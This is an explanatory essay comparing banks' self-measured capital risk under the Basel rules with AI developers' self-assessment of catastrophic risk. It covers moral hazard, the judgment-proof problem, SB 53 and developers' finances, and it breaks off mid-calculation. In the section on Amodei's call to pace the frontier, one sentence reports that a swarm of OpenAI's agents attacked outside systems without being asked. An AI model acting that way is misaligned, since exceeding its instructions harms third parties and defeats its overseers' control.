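# Who bears the loss when an AI developer misjudges its own risk: the bank comparison

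## How banks came to measure their own risk, and who was meant to bear the losses

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Since the late 1990s, regulators in the major economies have let large banks calculate much of that requirement themselves, using statistical models that the banks build and a supervisor approves. Developers of the most capable AI systems now assess their own risk too. They test their models for dangerous abilities, judge whether those abilities could lead to a catastrophe, and publish a summary. In both cases, a regulator or the public relies on a firm's estimate of the risk it creates. Banks and AI developers differ in many ways, but banking has almost three decades of experience with self-assessment, including one major failure. The argument for trusting banks' own numbers always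 rested on who loses money when those numbers are wrong.

### Who loses first

A bank might have assets worth 100, mostly loans, funded with 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. The 8 is the bank's capital. Capital is the part of the funding that nobody can demand back, not cash in a vault, so it shrinks first when the assets lose value.

If borrowers default and the loans lose 5, the assets are worth 95. The depositors are still owed 92, so the shareholders bear the whole loss and their stake falls from 8 to 3. If the loans lose 15, the assets are worth 85, but the depositors are still owed 92. The shareholders lose only their 8, because the law limits their liability to what they put in. The depositors, or whoever insured the deposits, bear the other 7.

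*Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries* (McCulloch, 1978) describes the choice shareholders face when a bank is short of capital. If the assets are worth more than the deposits, the shares still have value, and the owners will raise new money to restore the missing capital. If the assets are worth less, the owners do better to let the bank fail and leave the insurer to cover the difference. McCulloch left out the value of the bank's charter and customer relationships. Economists call this franchise value, meaning the value of the future profits that owners lose if the bank fails. It can lead owners to rescue a bank even when its assets are worth less than its deposits.

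A flat requirement of 8 for every 100 of assets would treat a government bond and a loan to a property speculator alike. Regulators therefore use risk weights. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts when they compute required capital:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

Under an 8% capital requirement, a loan of 100 with a weight of 100% needs capital of 8. With a weight of 50% it needs only 4, so the same capital can support two such loans instead of one. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the weight. The 8% comes from the 1988 accord of the Basel Committee, a body of central bankers and bank supervisors whose members put its standards into national law. In that accord the regulators set the weights themselves.

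### The two permissions

The Basel Committee first let banks use internal models for market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions. In 1993 it had proposed a standard calculation for all banks. Banks asked to use the models they already ran, and the Committee agreed, on terms set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996).

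The models produce a figure called value-at-risk. A ten-day value-at-risk of 10 at the 99% level means the bank estimates it will lose more than 10 in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The bank recomputes the figure every day from at least a year of price data. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average over the last sixty business days.

Banks objected to the multiplier of three. Some argued that their models measured risk precisely enough to need no multiplier. The Basel Committee did not fully trust the models, even at the start. It replied that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual bell curve implies, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot capture exceptional events. It also pointed out that many banks scaled up their own figures when they allocated capital internally.

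The multiplier also depends on the bank's record. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with its model's limit for that day. A day when the loss exceeds the limit is a value-at-risk exception. The comparison uses one-day figures because a trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a longer test to be meaningful. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. The multiplier stays at 3 if there are four or fewer exceptions. It rises in steps from 3.40 at five exceptions to 3.85 at nine, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. It rises to 4 almost automatically at ten, and a supervisor who finds severe problems can forbid the bank to use the model.

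This penalty only partly deters a bank from understating its risk. The Basel Committee conceded that a count of exceptions cannot reliably separate good models from bad ones, and its probability tables show how often a bad model can pass. Suppose a bank's value-at-risk figures cover its losses on 98% of days rather than 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, the figures are about 12% too low, yet the bank will still have four exceptions or fewer in 44% of years. Its multiplier averages roughly 3.32, against 3.05 for an accurate model. On a true value-at-risk of 10, the understating bank's capital charge averages about 29, and the accurate bank's 30.5. The penalty removes more than half of the gain from understating, and the rest of the deterrent has to come from the supervisor's suspicion or the bank's own wish to know the truth. Banks that use internal models for market risk still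 face a backtest under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of its current rulebook in force since January 2023.

The second permission, in 2004, covered credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It mattered more because loans make up most of what an ordinary bank owns. Under the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), usually called Basel II, a bank may, with its supervisor's approval, estimate the probability that each borrower will default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose on a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time. A formula written by the Committee turns the bank's estimates into a risk weight. The Committee did not let banks use full models of their loan portfolios to set the capital requirement, citing worries about reliability and comparability.

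It said it went as far as it did to make capital requirements follow actual risk more closely and to push banks toward better risk management. It meant to keep total capital in the system roughly the same while giving banks an incentive to adopt the advanced methods, which in practice was the prospect of a lower requirement.

Credit estimates are also much harder to check than estimates of trading losses. A bank can test a value-at-risk model on 250 trading days a year, but it gets only one default rate a year for each class of borrower. Many good years may pass before a recession tests its credit estimates properly.

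### Why the banks' numbers seemed trustworthy

Two beliefs supported both permissions. The first was that a bank knows its borrowers and positions better than an examiner who visits occasionally. The second was that a bank whose owners bear the first losses has its own reasons to want an accurate model, because it uses the model to price loans and to decide how much to lend to whom. If the bank's risk estimates are too low, it lends at a loss, and if they are too high, it turns away good business. On this view, the regulator can use estimates that the bank would have worked hard to get right anyway.

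Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, testified at a U.S. Congress hearing on October 23, 2008 that in his experience, loan officers knew far more about the risks and about their borrowers than even the Federal Reserve's best regulators. But he said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best guardians of their own shareholders' money. He said those who had relied on that self-interest, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief."

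In his testimony, Greenspan gave two different kinds of explanation for what went wrong. The first was that lenders and the firms that bundled mortgages into securities believed they could sell the results so quickly that their shareholders' capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of the loans. This is a failure of loss-bearing, which means having one's own money at risk if an estimate is wrong. The second was that the data in the risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. He said that models fitted to times of stress would have produced much higher capital requirements. Loss-bearing doesn't directly fix this second problem, because an owner with everything at stake can want a correct estimate and still lack the data to make one.

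### What guarantees did to the motive

Selling the loans was one way to escape the losses. Government guarantees offered another, and they had been in place for much longer.

Deposit insurance exists to stop runs. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, and no need to ask how risky the bank is. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that such a guarantee can be priced as a put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price, however far its market price has fallen. As McCulloch explains it, deposit insurance in effect lets the bank, meaning its shareholders and depositors together, sell its assets to the insurer for the face value of what it owes. If the bank owes depositors 92 and its assets are worth 85, the option is worth 7. Options gain value when the price of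 the underlying asset swings more widely, so this one gains value as the bank's portfolio becomes more volatile.

Suppose the bank from before can hold safe assets that will be worth 100 next year, or a gamble that will be worth either 120 or 80 with equal chances. Both are worth 100 on average (ignoring interest). With the safe assets, the shareholders end up with 8. With the gamble, they end up with either 28 or nothing, which averages 14. The extra 6 comes from the insurer, who pays out 12 half of the time. If the shareholders had put in 20 instead of 8, they would finish with either 40 or nothing, so the gamble would earn them nothing extra on average. Capital therefore absorbs losses before they reach depositors and the insurer, and it also removes the owners' reason to gamble at the insurer's expense.

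The option causes trouble if nobody charges the bank for it. Uninsured depositors would demand higher interest from a bank that gambled, or leave, and an insurer could charge it a higher premium. McCulloch noted that American banks in the 1970s all paid the same premium, with rules on capital and activities meant to keep them fairly safe. Premiums now depend partly on risk, but they still do not adjust fully to the value of the guarantee, according to *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply*, a paper on the website of the US deposit insurer, the FDIC. The result is moral hazard, which means that a firm takes less care because someone else will bear some of the loss.

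Fegatelli (2010), in *The Misconception of the Option Value of Deposit Insurance*, argues that Merton misconceived the option's value and that later writers misused it to defend capital requirements that ignore risk. But the arithmetic of the example, in which limited liability and a fixed premium reward the gamble, does not depend on Merton's formula.

McCulloch doubted that examiners could always close a bank before its capital ran out. He thought the value of a bank's assets moves in jumps as well as in small steps, so even an examiner who watched constantly could find the bank deeply insolvent before there was time to act.

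Deposit insurance has written limits, but the rescues of 2008 protected creditors and firms that had no written promise of protection. Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program, and Greenspan told a congressional hearing that banks needed the support that only "the substitution of sovereign credit for private credit" could give. A rescue can harm incentives beforehand only if people expect it, and some investors evidently did expect one. John Snow, Treasury Secretary from 2003 to 2006, testified at the same hearing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage-finance companies that Congress had chartered. He said their debt traded like the government's own because buyers assumed an implied guarantee. He had wanted a regulator able to wind the companies down, to show markets that they were not too big to fail.

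An expectation of this kind is a state backstop, an explicit or expected government promise to cover losses above some level. A backstop can do damage even when the rescued firm's shareholders lose most of what they own. Lenders who expect to be repaid stop scrutinizing the firm's risks, so it can borrow at interest rates too low for those risks.

### Accuracy and understatement

Those who still bear a bank's losses have a reason to want its risk measured accurately. But the capital requirement rises with the risk that the bank reports, so the bank saves money by reporting a lower figure, whether or not the risk has fallen. Suppose the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, shareholders expect a return of 10%, and depositors accept 3%. A bank that gets the weight on its loan of 100 down from 100% to 50% can replace 4 of capital with 4 of deposits, which saves it 0.28 a year. Similar savings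 across a trillion-dollar balance sheet would be large.

The second incentive also eats away at the first. A bank that understates its risk holds less capital, and with less capital its owners bear less of any loss:

| Loss on assets of 100 | Capital of 8: shareholders bear | Capital of 8: depositors or insurer bear | Capital of 4: shareholders bear | Capital of 4: depositors or insurer bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
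| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 50 | 8 | 42 | 4 | 46 |

Shareholders lose the same amount in the last two rows because they can't lose more than their capital. They therefore lose nothing extra if a model fails to distinguish a loss of 15 from a loss of 50. Bearing losses gives owners a reason to estimate moderate losses accurately, but hardly any reason to do so for the largest ones.

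Regulators saw early that a bank measuring its own risk might aim for a low capital requirement rather than an accurate one. The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) warned that this could happen if a bank used its credit estimates only to compute regulatory capital, and that the bank would also have less reason to keep the estimates up to date. Under the Committee's "use test", the estimates a bank gives its supervisor must also play an essential role in how it approves loans, manages risk and allocates capital internally, so a bank that understates its default probabilities also misprices its own loans.

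The rule is clever because it ties the estimate a bank wants to keep low to the one it needs to get right. But the Basel Committee accepted that the two sets of estimates can reasonably differ, for instance in how a bank prices a long loan, as long as the bank documents the difference and can defend it. The rule also works only if the bank's owners care about the internal estimate. Using the estimate internally puts little extra pressure on a lender to get it right if the lender plans to sell the mortgage next month.

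After the crisis the Committee relied less on motive and more on blunt limits. One was a leverage ratio, which measures capital against total assets without risk weights, so a bank cannot reduce the requirement by reporting lower risk. In 2016 the Committee also proposed to end the use of internal models for loans to banks and large companies, and to set a floor for the results of the remaining models. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* objected that supervisors could already reject models they did not believe and that the leverage ratio was a sufficient backstop. The same article accepted the common view that Basel II had encouraged banks to mislead regulators. Studies of banks' reported figures have since found that banks understated risk where capital was costly.

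### Self-assessment at AI developers

In late 2026, an AI developer's self-assessment usually comes in two parts. A safety framework is a standing document in which the company describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report gives the results for a new model and is often part of the "system card" or "model card" that accompanies it.

California made much of this a legal duty with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as the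 risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes an AI system commits autonomously, or loss of control over the system.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Models used only internally can be dangerous too, so the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, these internal-use summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

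The law leaves the method to the developer. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch": it sets no particular standard for the disclosures, and a company explains whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk. The law has no counterpart to the banking rules' 99% level, year of price data or fixed formula. Developers also can't backtest their estimates as banks do, because that takes 250 observations a year and a catastrophe should never happen even once.

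AI developers also have different reasons from banks to understate risk. A bank that reports a higher default probability must hold more capital, whereas California imposes no extra requirement on an AI developer that reports a higher chance of catastrophe. But the developer's own framework may commit it to delay a release or add costly safeguards once an assessment crosses some threshold, and an alarming report can draw regulators' scrutiny. These consequences also grow with reported risk, and in a race between developers, a few months' delay may hurt a developer more than any capital charge would.

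SB 53 adds very little to the losses a developer would bear. It caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). At that dollar threshold, the penalty is at most 0.1 per cent of the damage. Other law may make the developer pay for the harm itself, but only up to what it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more. It is therefore an open question what would make a developer want its risk estimate to be right and report it honestly. Possible answers are its existing stake in its own survival, liability law, money secured before any accident, and regulators who check the risk for themselves.

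## What changes when the possible harm exceeds everything the firm owns

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but it can collect only what the company has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. This is bad for victims, and it also affects how careful the company is before any accident, because the company ignores damages it could never pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how much care such a company takes. One of its examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

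### Shavell's model

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm if one happens, and A the firm's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm:

society minimizes x + p(x)·L

The total is lowest at the level of care x* where the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Writing p′ for the change in the accident probability per extra dollar of care (a negative number), the condition is:

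−p′(x*)·L = 1

Now take a firm that must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. This rule is called strict liability. The firm pays L if it can, and otherwise everything it has. If it cares only about its average outcome, then:

the firm minimizes x + p(x)·min(L, A)

When A is smaller than L, its condition becomes:

−p′(x)·A = 1

The only change in the firm's condition is that its assets, A, have replaced the possible harm, L. With less to lose, the firm stops spending on care while another dollar would still reduce expected harm by more than a dollar. If A is low enough, even the first dollar isn't worth it to the firm. Because the condition no longer includes L, the firm takes the same care whether the possible harm is twice its assets or a thousand times them.

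Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion safety measure would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the measure is worth $10 billion to society. A firm with $130 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.5% of $130 billion, or $650 million, and would turn the measure down. A firm with $1 trillion to lose would reduce its expected loss by $5 billion and would buy it.

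Suppose also that every further $1 billion halves the remaining chance, and that firms can buy part of a measure. Under strict liability, firms would then choose as follows:

| What the firm could lose | Value to the firm of the first $1 billion measure | Spending it chooses | Remaining chance of the harm | Spending plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $0.65 billion | nothing | 1% | $20.0 billion |
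| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.58% | $12.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.14% | $5.7 billion |
| $2 trillion (the full harm) | $10 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.07% | $5.2 billion |

A firm that stands to lose an amount equal to half the harm leaves the chance of disaster twice as high as is best for society, but the total cost is only about 8% above the minimum. If the firm stands to lose only an eighth of the harm, the total cost is more than double the minimum. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on whether a developer counts only its cash as being at stake or its franchise value too.

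### Negligence, release and testing

Under the other main liability rule, negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell sets at x*. Full care then frees the firm from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. In the example, full care costs $3.8 billion. A firm with $1 trillion at stake that took less care would spend $2.8 billion on care and expect to pay $1.4 billion in damages, for a total of $4.2 billion, so full care is cheaper. With these numbers, any firm with more than about $736 billion at stake takes full care under negligence, while under strict liability a firm would need to have the whole $2 trillion at stake to do so. A firm with $250 billion at stake still saves money by being negligent, at an expected cost of $2.2 billion.

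Shavell treated care as effort that does not use up the firm's assets. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, because the firm would have lost some of the money it spends on safety anyway if an accident had happened. In the example, an accident happens at most 1% of the time, so this effect makes care only about 1% cheaper, and negligence still produces more care, as Shavell found. A bigger difficulty is that courts must know what due care is to apply the negligence rule. That is hard to settle for frontier AI, where even California's statute leaves the method of assessment to the developer.

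Liability also affects whether a firm undertakes an activity. Under strict liability, a judgment-proof firm compares the activity's benefit with x + p(x)·A, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and A is its assets. The true cost is x + p(x)·L, where L is the full harm and exceeds A, so the firm goes ahead too often. Negligence does no better, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Even a firm that could pay for the full harm therefore has too little reason to forgo the activity.

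The same arithmetic applies to self-assessment. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% chance of a $2 trillion harm. Releasing it is worth $4 billion, and a test would show which kind it is. Without the test, the developer should hold the model back for society's sake, because the expected harm from release is $10 billion. With the test, the developer can safely release the model half the time, so the test is worth $2 billion to society.

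A developer with $250 billion at stake would expect to lose only $2.5 billion by releasing the model, even if it knew the model was dangerous. That is less than the $4 billion it would gain. It would release the model whatever the test showed, so it has no financial reason to run the test. It doesn't have to lie about its risk, because it can avoid finding out. Once a developer has more than $400 billion at stake, a bad result would change its decision. At $1 trillion, it values the test at $2 billion, the same as society does.

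Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person buys full coverage, 70 percent of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise bear. In his model, a firm that cares only about its average loss buys no coverage, and a more cautious firm buys none if its assets are below a certain level.

If the law makes full coverage compulsory, the firm will take the efficient level of care when the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't observe it, the firm has no reason to take any care, and the risk may be higher than if the firm were uninsured and could lose its own assets.

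### What the developers have to lose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, so its finances are now public. On September 30 it held $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (Eastmoney, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a total of $146.6 billion by including a credit line, but lenders might not honor it if Anthropic faced ruinous claims.

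When its share offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, both before fees. With the September figure, the total is about $250 billion, less whatever the company has used since. In under two months, the value to Anthropic of the $1 billion measure in the example rose from about $0.66 billion to $1.25 billion, even if the company's technology became no more dangerous.

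The owners' stake is far larger than the cash. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading (Cirrone and Chu 2026, *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so most of this value comes from profits that investors expect in later years. On a stake of $1.3 trillion, the safety measure is worth $6.5 billion.

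Victims could never collect $1.3 trillion, because a catastrophe would probably destroy most of the expected profits. The owners would still lose those profits, and the amount they stand to lose deters the firm even if victims can't collect it. A developer could therefore have strong reasons to be careful and still be unable to pay most of what it owed.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity over the next two decades, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic gets computing power in return for this money, so the commitments are not ordinary debts. But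 if a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts. In US bankruptcy, suppliers without collateral generally rank equally with accident victims. If suppliers had claims of $500 billion and victims had claims of $2 trillion, the victims would get four-fifths of whatever was left for the two groups.

The commitments could also weaken the company's caution before any accident. If growth stalled and the share price collapsed, the owners would have large bills to meet and little left to lose, so they could profit from a gamble, much like the owners of a thinly capitalized bank. This is unlikely while the company is worth more than a trillion dollars, but valuations that rest on distant profits can fall quickly.

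Shavell's firm is a single decision-maker that bears its own losses, and Anthropic does not quite fit that description. Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so most of the cash at risk came from investors. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share that carries no claim on profits. They also own ordinary shares, so they would lose money too.

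The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A board that took this duty seriously would count some of the harm that the model leaves out. But under Delaware law, shareholders can enforce the duty, while outsiders whom the company might injure cannot.

Less is known about OpenAI, which is still private. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts its latest valuation target at $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier one. A target is not a price anyone has paid, and it doesn't show how much cash OpenAI could pay out.

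Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can draw on a large business outside AI. It made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and ended that year with shareholders' equity of about $325 billion. It could pay for larger accidents out of current earnings than a developer that depends on investors' money. A ban on its AI products would leave much of its other income intact, so losing its AI business would hurt Alphabet less than it would hurt Anthropic.

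### How large the harm could be

No AI system has yet caused a disaster costing trillions of dollars, so estimates have to draw on other kinds of disaster. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at $10 billion. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on payment systems would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion, about half of it in lost income and the rest in deaths and poor health.

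| Event | Estimated cost | Share that $250 billion would cover | Share that $1.3 trillion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | all | all |
| Fukushima, 2011 | $190 billion | all | all |
| Lloyd's hypothetical attack on payments | $3.5 trillion | 7% | 37% |
| Covid-19, United States only | $16 trillion | 1.6% | 8% |

The judgment-proof problem therefore covers only some of the harms that the law calls catastrophic. Anthropic could pay many times over for an incident at California's $1 billion threshold. It could now also pay for a disaster as costly as Fukushima, which would have exceeded all its cash and investments in September. For harms in this range, full liability would give a developer of Anthropic's size roughly the right incentive, if courts could trace the harm to it. A startup with $1 billion would be judgment-proof for all but the smallest of these harms.

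The problem becomes severe at the scale of a pandemic, where the $2 trillion in the worked example is a reasonable figure. US agencies value each death prevented at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At $10 million each, 200,000 deaths come to $2 trillion, not counting economic damage.

Any such figure for AI is very uncertain. The cost of a past pandemic gives some idea of what an engineered one might do, but a developer also needs to know how much more likely its model makes one, given that people can already use textbooks and other companies' models. There is little data on that. Estimates of the worst outcomes also differ enormously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In its prospectus,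 the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Extreme outcomes can dominate expected harm even when they are very unlikely. Suppose a developer has $1.3 trillion at stake and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Its expected loss is $13 billion, or 65% of the $20 billion expected harm. Adding a 0.1% chance of a separate $100 trillion disaster, roughly a year of the world's output, raises expected harm by $100 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $1.3 billion. Its share of the total falls to about 12%. A developer may therefore seem to have strong reason to be careful when only moderate disasters are counted, yet bear very little of the total risk when rare, enormous ones are included.

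### Three differences from banks

People who lend to a bank have a contract with it, so they can charge for its risks or refuse to lend. Where deposit insurance removes their reason to do either, the insurer can act in their place.

Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with an AI model's help may never have used the model. Unlike a bank's creditors, that person could not have charged the developer more for taking risks or withdrawn their money, and no insurer was acting on their behalf. Bank failures also hurt strangers, such as people who lost their jobs after 2008, but the core losses fall on people who chose to deal with the bank or on an insurer that agreed to cover them.

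Those core losses also have a ceiling. A bank with deposits of 92 and no other debts cannot cost its depositors and their insurer more than 92. A capital requirement of 8% therefore covers a known fraction of the worst case, and the worst case grows only as the bank grows. (Derivatives and the damage to the wider economy complicate this, but a regulator can still read most of a bank's obligations off its accounts.)

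Nothing on an AI developer's balance sheet limits the harm that its model could do. Anthropic's $250 billion would cover 12.5% of a $2 trillion harm, more than the 8% in the bank example, but only 1.6% of a $16 trillion harm. A small company that released an equally dangerous model might cover almost nothing. Regulators could not set a developer's capital requirement as a percentage of its assets, as in the bank formula, because those assets are a poor measure of the danger. They would need an estimate of the possible harm, and a developer, like a bank, would have reason to keep that estimate low.

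Finally, the courts still function after a bank fails. Depositors can prove what the bank owes them, and a liquidator can sell its loans and share out the proceeds. After an AI catastrophe, victims might be unable to prove a claim. If an attacker used several AI tools, or if investigators never learned which model the attacker had used, the developer might pay nothing even if it had the money.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the chance that a firm escapes liability from the problem of insolvency. Economists had tended to treat the two together. A firm that expects to escape liability half of the time minimizes x + p(x)·½·min(L, A), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, L is the harm and A is the firm's assets. With $1 trillion at stake in damages, it takes only as much care as a firm that has $500 billion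 at stake and is certain to pay. More assets reduce the insolvency problem but don't help investigators find the right defendant.

In the worst cases, such as human extinction or a collapse of government, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps no claimant. The developer would therefore face no liability, however rich it was, and no insurance policy or trust fund would pay out. Its staff and owners would suffer too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But even if they hold back their own system, a rival's could cause the same harm.

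## The view that developers already have enough to lose

Accident victims can collect only what a developer has left after a disaster, but the developer's owners can lose far more than that. On one view, this already gives the largest developers enough reason to assess their risks accurately, without new liability rules or money set aside in advance.

### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic's owners have about $1.3 trillion at stake, so they should want to know about any danger that could ruin them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes a firm's franchise value (the value of its expected future profits) as well as its current assets. In the model, a firm that is more likely to go bankrupt from an accident than from poor business can take more care than is best for society.

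Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, compared developers' 2025 finances with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The largest technology companies could easily have paid it. Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the main problem with developers' incentives. But the ability to pay $20 billion is weak evidence that a company could pay for a $2 trillion harm.

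Founders and senior staff often hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, while an outside investor can spread money across hundreds of companies. A disaster would therefore often do the most financial harm to the people who know most about a model's dangers.

Customers also punish unreliable products. Trout points out that chatbots' tendency to make up facts has slowed their adoption for high-stakes work, so a developer that fixed the problem would gain a large advantage. But this pressure works best for frequent failures that customers notice, and a developer wins few sales by working to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

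One accident could also harm a whole industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident. In the United States, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to a public and regulatory backlash that hurt the nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. American plant owners came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation. AI developers have a similar reason to watch one another.

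However, the nuclear plant owners set up the institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it worked alongside a federal regulator that could revoke their licenses. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Their shared reputation gave the owners a reason to keep bad news quiet as well as to prevent accidents, which is a serious problem if the public has to rely on the industry's own risk reports.

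A shared reputation also encourages free-riding. Suppose an accident caused by one careless developer would wipe out $5 trillion of value across the industry, including $1 trillion of the developer's own. Its owners would bear only a fifth of the loss.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei focuses on what a developer can gain from being careful rather than on what it could lose. He says Anthropic can lower the risk from the whole industry by building AI carefully and succeeding commercially. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that its responsible practices attract talented people and so push rivals to adopt similar practices, and that its detailed risk analyses help society oversee AI. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe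 AI.

His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says similar pressure sometimes comes from customers and the media.

Amodei gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can check whether a company publishes a risk report, but would find it much harder to check whether the probabilities in it are right. A company that honestly reports a high risk may also look worse than a rival that never assessed the risk. Competition for reputation could therefore produce more reports without making them more accurate.

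Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also sees a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead speeds up the whole field. By September 2026 he had decided that more was needed, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called for slower progress. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked to. In November he also proposed legislation.

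Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Whether he would delay is a fair test of his priorities, though a defender of the race to the top would answer that a careful company needs money to stay ahead.

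### Valuable charters and cautious banks

Economists made a similar argument about banks long before anyone made it about AI. A bank needs a charter, or license, to operate, and the charter adds to the bank's franchise value when the law limits how many banks can compete. *Deregulation and Bank Financial Policy* (Marcus, 1984) models how this value affects a bank's incentive to gamble at the deposit insurer's expense. In the model, a bank does best by protecting its charter if the charter is valuable and by gambling if its prospects are poor.

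The bank with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital shows how this works. Safe assets left its shareholders with 8, while the gamble left them with either 28 or nothing, an average of 14. Now suppose they also own a charter worth F, which they lose if the bank fails:

safe assets: 8 + F

gamble: ½ × (28 + F) = 14 + ½F

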